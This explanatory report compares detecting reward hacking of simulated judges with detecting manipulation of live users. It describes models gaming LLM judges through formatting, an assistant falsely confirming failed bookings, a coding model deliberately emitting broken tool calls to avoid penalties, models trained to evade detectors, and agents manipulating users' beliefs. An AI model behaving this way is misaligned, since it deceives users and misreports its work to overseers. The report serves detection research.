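# Whether exploiting a simulated human judge is easier to detect than manipulating live human judges

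## Live judges, fixed human models, and what counts as detection

Developers train and test many AI agents by scoring what the agents do. Sometimes a living person supplies the score, as when a user clicks thumbs up or a paid rater picks the better of two answers. Often a program supplies it instead, by predicting how people would judge. An agent scored by people may learn to flatter or mislead them into approving, and an agent scored by a program may learn to exploit the program's mistakes. Developers who choose between the two methods, or mix them, need to know which failure they would find sooner and more reliably.

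A live judge is a person who rates or rewards the agent and whom the agent can influence. A human model is a fixed program that stands in for a human judge. An exploit is behaviour that gets a high score from a human model because of an error in that model. Manipulation is influence on a live judge that raises the agent's rating or reward without improving the outcome for that person.

### Training on human feedback

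Most work on these failures grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Then people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices: a network that gives each answer a number, with higher numbers for the kind of answer people preferred. Finally an optimisation algorithm samples answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model and shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the last step as

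$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r(x,y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the language model in training, and π_ref is a copy of it from before this step. The second term charges the model for drifting away from that copy, and β sets the price. Developers add the charge because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and under enough optimisation its scores keep climbing while the answers get worse.

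In that last step, the agent trains against a frozen summary of verdicts that people gave earlier. It can exploit the summary, but it has no live judge to manipulate unless the developer collects new verdicts from people who have been using the agent.

Reward models are one of three common kinds of human model:

- A reward model, as above, is a network that a developer has fitted to people's comparisons.
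- An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that receives written instructions, a question and two answers, and replies with its choice. Developers often turn the sampling randomness down to zero so that its ratings vary less.
- A simulated user is an LLM that plays the person talking to the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, point out that it usually does two jobs, writing the user's side of the conversation and rating the agent afterwards.

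Simulated users have become more elaborate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, orders them from cooperative customers with a task to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones, with more complicated reward schemes at each stage. A reward model or an LLM judge typically reads a finished output, whereas a simulated user responds to what the agent has just written. This matters for detection because an agent can steer a simulated user within a conversation, although the next conversation starts with the same unaltered program.

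Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a piece of AI feedback costs less than a cent. But thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users are free to the provider. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for the growing interest in training directly on these clicks.

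### Three quantities and three failures

Three quantities describe any outcome that an agent produces:

- M is the score that the human model gives it.
- H is the uninfluenced verdict: what a person would say of the outcome if the agent had had no effect on them.
- V is the real value of the outcome to the people it affects.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use a similar scheme, with a true reward, a reward from human raters, and a cheap proxy for the raters that is used in training. The human raters' reward matches H only loosely, because the raters read whatever the model wrote, including persuasive arguments. Their ratings are therefore live verdicts and may be higher than H.

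With these quantities the failures separate.

In a **model-only error**, M is high and H is low, so anyone who looked at the outcome would reject it. Lambert's examples come from over-optimised language models that repeat themselves or switch language partway through. Wen and colleagues cite an older summariser, trained on the word-overlap score ROUGE, that produced barely readable summaries.

In a **shared error**, people make the same mistake as the program, so M and H are both high while V is low. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote code, and the proxy reward was whether the code passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose that proxy because their human evaluators behaved much like it, writing 2.4 simple tests per program on average. After training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the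 share that were correct barely changed. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk by a Google DeepMind safety researcher, gives an everyday example. She asks an agent for a reservation at a restaurant that is full, and the agent hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with hers. She sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, but V is low because it also counts the diner who lost the table.

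**Manipulation raises the live verdict above H through influence, without improving V.** It can happen without a human model. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant trains on her future satisfaction, and soothing her health worries satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly but content with the help she got.

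Some cases fall between shared error and manipulation. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the model gave an answer and an argument for it, and the argument was both part of the output and a way to influence the rater.

H is the hardest of the three quantities to pin down. Nobody can observe it in a person whom the agent has already influenced, and people disagree about which state of a person counts as uninfluenced. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates the exposure at −100, but he rates it at +100 if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. A system rewarded according to Bob's current ratings will accept the one-off loss and then gain at every later step, so over any horizon longer than two steps its best policy is to convert him. Using a frozen model of Bob's original ratings removes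 that incentive. But if the developer happens to freeze the ratings after the conversion, the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories indefinitely, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They also note that a different story around the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, so the mathematics does not determine whose verdict should count as H.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier tried a practical stand-in. For a recommender system, which picks the items in a user's feed, they took as their baseline the way a user's preferences would drift if the feed were random. They then scored a recommender by

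$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\,[\,x_t \cdot u_t \;-\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\mathrm{safe}}\,]$$

Here x_t is the item the user chose at step t, u_t is the user's preferences after exposure to the recommender, and u_t^safe is the preferences the user would have had under the baseline. Each product measures how much the user values the item, so D is close to the live verdict minus H, summed over time. A large D means that users value the feed far more with the preferences it gave them than they would have with their baseline preferences. The paper tests the measure only on simulated users, where it rated a recommender with a long planning horizon 35% worse than a short-sighted one. The paper also acknowledges that the measure will penalise some safe policies, since no list of acceptable shifts is complete.

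### Two set-ups

Human models appear in two quite different set-ups, and arguments about detection often slide from one to the other.

In a fully simulated set-up, the world and the judge are both programs. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant in such a set-up, using language models to play users who asked for advice or bookings and then rated the replies. The assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. Because the users and bookings were simulated, these false reports affected no real person.

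In the other set-up, the agent acts in the real world and a human model scores the result. Suppose Dragan's booking agent worked for a real customer and an LLM judge read its log afterwards. The log shows a confirmed table, so M is high. The diner who lost the table is a real person who may well ring the restaurant, but the call cannot affect M. The developer would hear about it only through some channel separate from the score.

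A developer can replay an output to a fixed judge whether the world around it is real or simulated, but can rerun the whole episode only if the world is simulated too. Complaints are possible only when real people are involved. Full simulation is harmless only until release, since an assistant that has learned to lie to simulated customers may also lie to real ones if nobody notices first.

### Four measures of detection

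"Easier to detect" can refer to at least four measures. The chance of detection is the share of real failures that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outcomes that it flags. Detection delay is the time, or the number of people affected, between the start of a failure and its discovery. The harm done before discovery depends on this delay and on how bad each case is. In a full simulation, a failure may go undetected for months without harming anyone, while an agent that handles real customers' money could do lasting damage in an afternoon.

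The obvious check for a model-only error, comparing M with what some people say and flagging any gap, would produce constant false alarms if every gap were treated as an exploit. Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail customer service, with 451 people across 165 tasks, keeping the agent the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings from separate groups of people differed by roughly 0.03, while ratings from twelve general-purpose LLMs differed from the human ratings by 0.22 to 0.28. Simulated feedback was also uniformly more positive than people's. The study involved no training against those simulators, so the gap existed before any agent had learned to exploit it. One reservation is that the participants were crowd workers playing scripted customers, with no flight of their own at stake.

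Individual raters add further noise to the comparison. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the proxy reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, and two humans correlated with each other at only 0.63. A disagreement between the proxy and one person is therefore nearly as unremarkable as one between two people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Using more raters averages out the noise, but rerunning the same LLM judge doesn't remove its bias.

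### The case for each side

The argument that exploits are easier to detect rests on the human model being a fixed object. A developer can inspect it, attack it and replay verdicts from it before any customer meets the agent, and can do so at length because each verdict costs under a cent. For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues urge roughly this order of work, in which developers learn a model of users from past data, estimate what a new policy would do to them, and only then decide whether to deploy it. Wen and colleagues add that an exploit that works only on the proxy does less harm than one that works on people, because people who recognise a bad output can refuse it. But the argument also needs some source of information other than the human model. Wang and colleagues observe that a flawed proxy may give a valid proof and a fabricated one exactly the same score, in which case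 replaying the score would not help the developer tell them apart.

On the other side, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, trains its Composer model on live users, updating it from their reactions as often as every five hours. They write that in simulated training a model that cheats "simply posts a higher score", whereas real users trying to get work done object, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. Zhou and colleagues' results lend this some support, since people pushed back after an agent's error, while the simulated customers tended to quietly change their approach.

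The Cursor researchers compare live users with full simulation, so their argument does not cover a set-up in which a human model scores real outcomes and real people can still complain. They also concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, though harder to get away with. Their two examples exploit the rules that turn reactions into a score, and neither involves manipulating a user. Composer deliberately emitted broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the pipeline discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The researchers say they caught the second exploit through monitoring, and their accompanying chart tracks how often Composer made edits.

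## Replaying and rechecking a suspicious score

A score that climbs quickly during training can mean that the agent has improved or that it has found an error in the judge. If the judge is a human model, the developer can investigate by replay, giving the same judge the same output again, either unchanged or altered in one respect. A full diagnosis has six steps:

1. Freeze the judge.
2. Log the outputs along with their scores.
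3. Score the same outputs again to measure noise.
4. Run a reference check, which is a measure of quality that does not depend on the judge, such as a known correct answer.
5. Change the form of the outputs, keep the content, and score them once more.
6. Compare the run with other training runs.

### One run out of sixteen

Jinyan Su found a good test case by accident while training language models to decline questions that have no answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that paired four small models with four reward mixtures. Part of the reward came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which graded answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. Su also tested every run on 150-question samples from other sets, including SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions. GPT-4o graded the SimpleQA answers too, though no run had trained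 on that set.

Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked ordinary. In the other, the model Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA. Its SimpleQA accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its HotpotQA accuracy rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same stretch. Su thought such a sudden jump on questions the model had never trained on looked more like an exploit than learning.

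GPT-4o stood in for a human grader. Its instructions, taken from OpenAI's SimpleQA test, included the correct answer, the model's answer, and worked examples of each grade, so it could grade by comparing the two answers without knowing any facts itself. Judging tasks don't get much easier than this, so an exploit here is a bad sign for judges that have no answer key.

### Freezing, logging and scoring again

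To freeze a judge, the developer fixes everything that could change a verdict: the model version, the wording of the instructions, the reply length limit, and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Su's judge ran at a temperature of 0.5, so it could give the same answer different grades. If a judge runs on another company's servers, it stays frozen only as long as that company keeps offering the same version.

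The log has to contain the outputs themselves so that discrepancies like the one in Su's results can be checked. The training curve reached about 95%, but GPT-4o passed only 31.3% of the answers on a fixed SimpleQA sample from the end of training. Su does not explain the difference. Sampling error can't account for it, because the standard error of a 31.3% pass rate on 150 questions is about 4 percentage points. The two figures must come from different answers or different grading conditions. The curve may reflect another saved version of the model or other settings for generating answers. Anyone who had the answers behind the curve could regrade them to find out. The rest of Su's diagnosis concerns the end-of-training sample, so it explains the 31.3% but not the 95%.

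Su then had the same judge grade the same answers five more times. On SimpleQA the pass rate ranged from 32.0% to 34.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and on HotpotQA it averaged 50.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Between 95% and 97% of individual answers got the same grade in all five rounds. This rules out a lucky round of grading, but it doesn't show that the grades are right, since a biased judge can be just as consistent as a good one.

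### Checking against the known answer

For the reference check, Su searched each response for the correct answer or its significant words. On SimpleQA, the judge passed 47 of 150 responses (31.3%), but only 6.7% of all responses contained a match. About 40 of the passed responses did not contain the correct answer. Before training, the model's match rate was 8.0%, so this check showed no sign that training had taught it new facts. On HotpotQA, the judge passed 50.7% of responses, and 16.0% contained a match.

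A text search is a crude check because it can miss a correct answer in unusual wording and can credit a response that mentions the right name but reaches a wrong conclusion. It disagreed with the judge on other runs too. For the larger Qwen3-8B model, two of the six answers that the judge passed lacked the reference. Errors of this size do not matter much when the gap is 40 answers.

This looks like a model-only error, as defined in the previous section. M was high, and H was presumably low, because a person comparing those answers with the key would have failed most of them. Su read outputs by hand but did not report separate human grades, so the low H is a fairly safe inference from the text search.

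### Changing the form and keeping the content

Su read the outputs, which suggested that the model had learned to write longer answers full of headings, bold text and bullet points, with sections labelled "Key context" and "Final Answer". To test whether the layout was raising the grades, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure answers from several runs without changing what they said, and had the same judge grade the new versions. Su then repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the rewriting. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge passed.

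| Model | SimpleQA, original | GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-5 rewrite | HotpotQA, original | GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-5 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Rewriting raised the ordinary models' scores every time, by 7 to 17 points. Three of the four rewrites slightly lowered the suspicious model's score, which fits Su's explanation that the model was already using the layout the judge scored highest. But the GPT-4o rewrite on SimpleQA raised the suspicious model's score by 10 points, nearly as much as it raised the ordinary models' scores, so the model had not fully exploited the judge's weakness on that set.

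GPT-4o and GPT-5 have far more factual knowledge than a model of Qwen3-4B's size, so either could have corrected an answer while tidying it. Su reports no text search on the rewritten answers, so some of the ordinary models' gains may be real corrections. Another useful test would have been to strip the headings from the suspicious model's answers and see how far its score fell.

Su's remedy was a five-line prompt, run at temperature 0, that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su reports no reward hacking in the many runs since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the remedy works, because only one run in 16 had exploited the old judge.

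### The pattern that a repeated exploit leaves

It was useful to compare the runs' answers as well as their scores. In the suspicious run, 59% of the HotpotQA answers contained headings of one particular level, and 55% contained an invented "Key context" section. In the other runs, these shares were at most 22% and 13%, respectively.

Exploiting a fixed judge tends to leave a trace in the training logs because the judge makes the same mistake every time. Answers with the feature that triggers the mistake earn more reward, so training makes the feature more common in each new batch. Any single answer may look fine, but a developer can use the logs to measure the rising share of high-scoring answers that have the feature.

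Researchers at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities planted such mistakes on purpose. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL, in which the training reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

J_unbiased is the score an ordinary LLM judge gives using a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge looks for one planted feature, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The weight α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The model in training receives only the sum, while the researchers see both parts. They planted four biases, one at a time: towards certain words, a rigid layout, warm closing phrases, and self-praise. They used each bias with two datasets, one of instructions and one of health questions, which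 made eight settings.

The model exploited the planted bias in six of the eight. In the other two, it apparently never produced the feature often enough to learn from it. The researchers dated the start of each exploit using both the gap between the sum and the clean score and the share of near-perfect-scoring answers that showed the feature. The starts ranged from step 68 to step 478. Exploits began sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers early in training. On health questions, self-praise went with worse answers at first and wasn't exploited until step 460, whereas warm closings had no such association and were exploited from step 68.

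CHERRL's clean score also comes from an LLM judge, so it is an imperfect reference. Two of the researchers regraded answers from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean scores by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How well automatic detectors do

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested detectors on the six exploited runs, giving them only the prompts, rubrics, answers, total scores and training steps, which a real developer would also have. Their own detector is an LLM with tools for reading logs and running calculations. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears, and then narrows down when it began to spread. It found an exploit in all six runs. Its better version dated the start to within 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run.

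Claude Code, a general-purpose coding assistant from Anthropic, also raised an alarm in all six runs but was less accurate about when the starts occurred. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three of the six, and giving it the scores did not help. It examined each step separately, so it couldn't detect a gradual change in style.

These results don't measure false alarms, because the researchers tested the detectors only on runs that contained an exploit. A detector that always raised the alarm would also have found all six. One result suggests that false alarms are a real concern. On the health questions with planted self-praise, one version of Claude Code reported longer answers as the exploit at step 158, about 300 steps before the planted one began, and the test counts this as a detection. The researchers could have gotten at least a first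 estimate of false alarms by including the two unexploited runs.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do measure false alarms. They automate the comparison that Su made by hand. For each answer y, software produces five versions with a different layout and five with different wording, and the judge scores them all. The test statistic is

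$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y)}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y) + \Delta_{\text{cnt}}(y) + \epsilon}$$

where Δ_fmt is the average fall in score when the layout changes, Δ_cnt is the average fall when the wording changes, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A G above 0.6 counts as gaming. In the paper's example of a sound summary, the falls are 0.08 for layout and 0.15 for wording, so G is about 0.35. In its example of a gamed answer they are 0.31 and −0.12, and G comes out at about 1.6, although the paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1. The wording changes are also mostly paraphrases, which ought not to alter the quality of an answer, so Δ_cnt is a loose measure of how much the judge cares about content.

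The paper addresses the gap in Su's rewriting test by using two language tools to check whether each rewritten answer still means the same as the original. Of the layout changes, 94.2% passed. When a rewrite failed this check, the false-alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

Human raters labelled 1,200 answers, on tasks from summarising to refusing unsafe requests, and found gaming in about 17% of them. The paper's headline result is that its detector caught 78.6% of gamed answers, and 74.2% of the answers it flagged were gamed. Those figures match the paper's row for summaries scored by GPT-4. Its table for the combined detector on all the answers gives 75.2% and 71.7%. At the headline rates, a developer who checked 1,000 answers would catch about 134 of 171 gamed ones and wrongly flag about 47 sound ones. That is accurate enough for choosing which answers a person should read, but not for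 discarding answers automatically.

An exploiting model is harder to detect when it knows how the detector works. When the researchers trained models with a description of the test and instructions to evade it, the chance of detection fell to 68.7% and the false-alarm rate rose to 12.3%.

The combined detector also includes a tracker that measures how closely the judge's scores agree with people's. In one experiment with a GPT-4 judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten saved versions of the model, and the tracker issued a warning at the fourth. Across the experiments, warnings came a median of three versions before raters noticed that the answers were getting worse. But the tracker is a form of reference check, because it needs human scores for comparison.

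*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the work, tested detectors that had a good reference. It covered only simulated environments, such as Atari games and robot simulations, for which experts had defined the true objective in advance, so the detectors could compare the agent's reward with that objective directly. They found 81.7% of the exploits, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct, which is only slightly better than the results on language models. Even with a known objective, detectors can flag sound behaviour. The later paper describes a simulated runner that the detector flagged for trying to move backwards early in training, which eventually led to a 12% saving in energy.

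### Why nobody can replay a person

Every step so far relies on the judge not changing between ratings. A person who rates an answer a second time remembers the first rating and may repeat it to be consistent. People also learn things between ratings, so a customer who liked a message confirming her flight will rate it very differently after reaching the airport and finding no booking. Expectations drift too, and an answer that impressed someone a year ago may seem ordinary now.

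Manipulation adds another difficulty because it changes the person whose original verdict the developer wants. Once Bob has come to believe conspiracy theories, nobody can ask the earlier Bob what he thinks. Akter and colleagues face a mild version of this problem with judges that developers update during training. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the judge to test against, but developers can't do the same with a user.

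A developer can see how a person responded to a manipulative answer or to an honest one, but never to both from the same starting point. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and usually address it by comparing groups.

To use a control group, the developer assigns users at random to the new agent or an older one and compares their average ratings. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference larger than chance would explain is an effect of the agent. Detecting a small effect takes many users. For a rise in thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 82%, the developer needs roughly 6,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the conventional 5% risk of a false positive. By comparison, Su's rescoring took 750 calls to a judge for each set of questions. The result is an average, so it doesn't identify which users the agent manipulated.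 Better service and successful flattery both raise ratings, so the developer also needs a second measure, such as whether the bookings exist.

**Crossover designs.** Each person uses both versions, half of them starting with version A and the other half with version B. Everyone then serves as their own comparison, which removes the large differences between individuals and cuts the number of people needed. For each person the developer subtracts the second rating from the first, and then takes half the difference between the two groups' averages. Any general change over time cancels out, and the expected result is

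$$(\tau_A - \tau_B) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)$$

Here τ is a version's effect on ratings while people use it, and λ is whatever effect remains after they switch. Medical trials keep λ small by leaving a gap between treatments so that the first drug can clear the body, but a belief or habit may outlast the gap. Suppose A flatters its users, B doesn't, and people who start with A go on giving the same raised ratings to B. Then λ_A equals the whole effect, and the trial's estimate is only half of it. A crossover design therefore works worst for lasting manipulation, which is probably the kind that matters most.

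A developer can also show a logged output to people who have never seen it, or show the original to one group and a plainly formatted version to another. For finished pieces of text, this comes quite close to replay. Individual raters disagree a good deal, but group averages are fairly stable, as in the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues. So when the live judge is a paid rater who reads one answer and moves on, the advantage of a fixed judge is mostly that it is cheaper. The advantage is much larger when the live judge is a user who has talked to an assistant for months. A stranger who reads the transcript has not had that experience, and may be baffled by the user's approval and unable to say what caused it.

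A simulated user falls between these cases. It responds to the agent as a person would, but the developer can restart the conversation from any point and try a different message, as often as needed.

### When there is no reference check

Without an answer key, Su could not have diagnosed the problem as fully, because only the text search, which relied on the key, showed that most of the passing answers were wrong. The rescoring would have looked reassuring, though the jump in the curve would still have looked odd. The rewriting test would have shown that GPT-4o favours headings, but a preference for headings isn't always a mistake. Akter and colleagues found detection somewhat harder on instruction-following tasks because a model that adds useful headings may really be improving.

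Replay is even less effective when the exploit is in the content. Akter and colleagues built 150 examples each of confident false statements, flattering agreement and invented citations. Their layout test caught only 11.7% to 18.3% of them, because a false statement remains false and persuasive in any layout. The tracker that compares the judge's scores with human scores caught 67% to 71%.

When nobody has a correct answer to check against, developers can compare a judge's scores with those of other judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model against one judge and evaluated it with a panel of three others from different model families. The panel showed that some training judges gave credit for criteria the other judges thought unmet. It also revealed a problem with the rubrics, because even strong judges that followed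 a rubric preferred some answers that judges without one rated worse overall.

A panel only helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. In CHERRL, the model that learned to praise itself on the instruction dataset scored 23.7 on a test with checkable instructions, while a model trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that some of the exploits happened to match the comparing model's preferences. A developer who had used Arena-Hard as the second opinion would have concluded that the self-praising model was better. Collecting new verdicts from people is an alternative, though people can also prefer wrong answers.

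## Searching for exploits offline, and what the same search would cost with people

Replay helps a developer who already suspects a score. A developer can also look for exploits before any training run has produced one, a practice known as red-teaming, after military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Red-teaming a human model is a loop:

1. Generate many outputs, using the agent or a model built to cheat.
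2. Select the outputs that the human model scores highest.
3. Run a reference check on them, using a known answer, a hidden test or a careful reader.
4. Record each high-scoring output that fails the check, and the feature that seems to have earned the score.
5. Retrain the human model on the recorded errors.
6. Start again, because different outputs may now score highest.

A developer can test every possible output when outputs are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a test in which reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The vocabulary has about 128,000 words, fragments and symbols in models built on Llama 3, and about 256,000 in those built on Gemma. At Lambert's price of about a dollar per human judgement, having one person judge the shorter list would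 cost about $128,000, and that person would read the last thousand entries less carefully than the first.

Recording and retraining can start from a small sample. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six features that seemed to earn undeserved credit, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. It then built training examples to counter such features and retrained three reward models. All three improved on two tests of these biases and kept most of their general ability.

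The loop needs a stopping rule. *ARES* (2026), a method for repairing a reward model along with the language model trained on it, stops searching when it has collected a target number of successful attacks or used up its attempts. Either way, the developer learns how many errors the search found in a given number of attempts but can't conclude that none remain. *ARES* also checks whether the repaired model has become too cautious and now refuses harmless requests.

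### Best-of-N sampling as a measured dose

A developer who searches for exploits has to decide how hard to push the human model. Best-of-N sampling makes the pressure adjustable. The developer draws N answers to the same prompt from an unchanged language model and keeps the one that the human model scores highest. The usual measure of the pressure is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, the same quantity that developers penalise in RLHF:

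$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats. To derive the formula, let u be the share of possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of N answers it has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average log of that density over the selected answers, which is log N + (N−1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/N for the best of N, this equals the formula above.

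With N = 32, the dose is 3.47 − 0.97, or about 2.5 nats. That is as much pressure as restricting the language model to the best-scoring 8% of its answers. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the dose, to about 400 per prompt at 5 nats and about 60,000 at 10 nats.

The formula assumes that no two of the N answers are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it gives an upper bound, which is not always exact. If a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is. The error is at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If N = 32 and every answer has a probability below one in a million, the error is at most 0.002 nats, so the formula works well for paragraphs but not for multiple-choice questions.

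Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the dose rises. Since they needed far more verdicts than they could afford to buy from people, they let a large reward model play the part of the human and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised against the small models and scored the results with the large one. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed

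$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where α and β depend on the small model's size and training data. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and then falls while the small model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

A developer with a reference check can therefore raise N offline and see where real quality stops improving. Some developers also use best-of-N in products to choose which answer a user sees. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which this selection inevitably starts to make answers worse.

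### Why training can push further

Best-of-N can only pick from answers that the starting model already gives. If an exploit has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, a developer who draws 32 answers will almost certainly not see it. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the previous one, so as an exploit becomes more common, the model can start to produce stranger versions of it. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while under best-of-N it grows only with the logarithm of N.

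According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarising could typically reach about 10 nats of KL divergence before real quality began to fall. A best-of-32 search reaches a quarter of that, but the two figures are only loosely comparable, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked more alike when compared by the reward model's score. A sensible target for an offline search is therefore a human-model score as high as later training is likely to reach.

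A modest search is especially likely to miss exploits when the human model's errors are rare and very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyses reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with a KL penalty. A sample of 32 answers would include few of these extreme cases, but reinforcement learning could gradually make them common.

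How far training can go before the human model stops being informative depends on how much people told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the real gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, σ is the spread in the real quality of answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimisation cannot increase the limit on real gain. Ten times as many comparisons raise that threshold by only about 2.3 nats. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, the square-root formula fitted the results closely. The constants are less dependable because the theory treats the quality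 of each answer as independent of every other, whereas a real reward model generalises between similar answers.

### Testing a preference model with 2.5 nats

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used best-of-N to test whether one of Anthropic's preference models (another name for reward models) rewarded answers that disempower users. By this they mean answers that feed distorted beliefs or replace the user's values and decisions with the assistant's. This experiment used no real users, but most of the paper covers real conversations, where users rated the potentially disempowering ones above average.

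Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations whose last message invited a disempowering answer, for example by asking the assistant to decide something for the user. The researchers told a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to validate users and give them firm directions, and had it answer each conversation ten times. They kept the 360 prompts most likely to draw disempowering answers. They then sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, and had Opus 4.5 classify the responses.

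The researchers compared the standard preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, with two artificial ones. One always chose an answer that avoided disempowerment and the other always chose one that supported it, which gave the lowest and highest rates of disempowering answers that selection could produce. With the standard model, the rate did not change substantially as N increased to 32.

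In one published example, a divorcing father asks what to do tonight about his crying daughter and her unfinished homework. The preference model gave a score of 1.85 to an answer that issued clear instructions. It gave 1.23 to an answer with similar advice that also told him he knew his daughter best and asked what felt right to him. Sharma and colleagues chose their examples to show the preference model favouring disempowering answers. Since the overall rate stayed flat, the model must have favoured the other kind about as often elsewhere.

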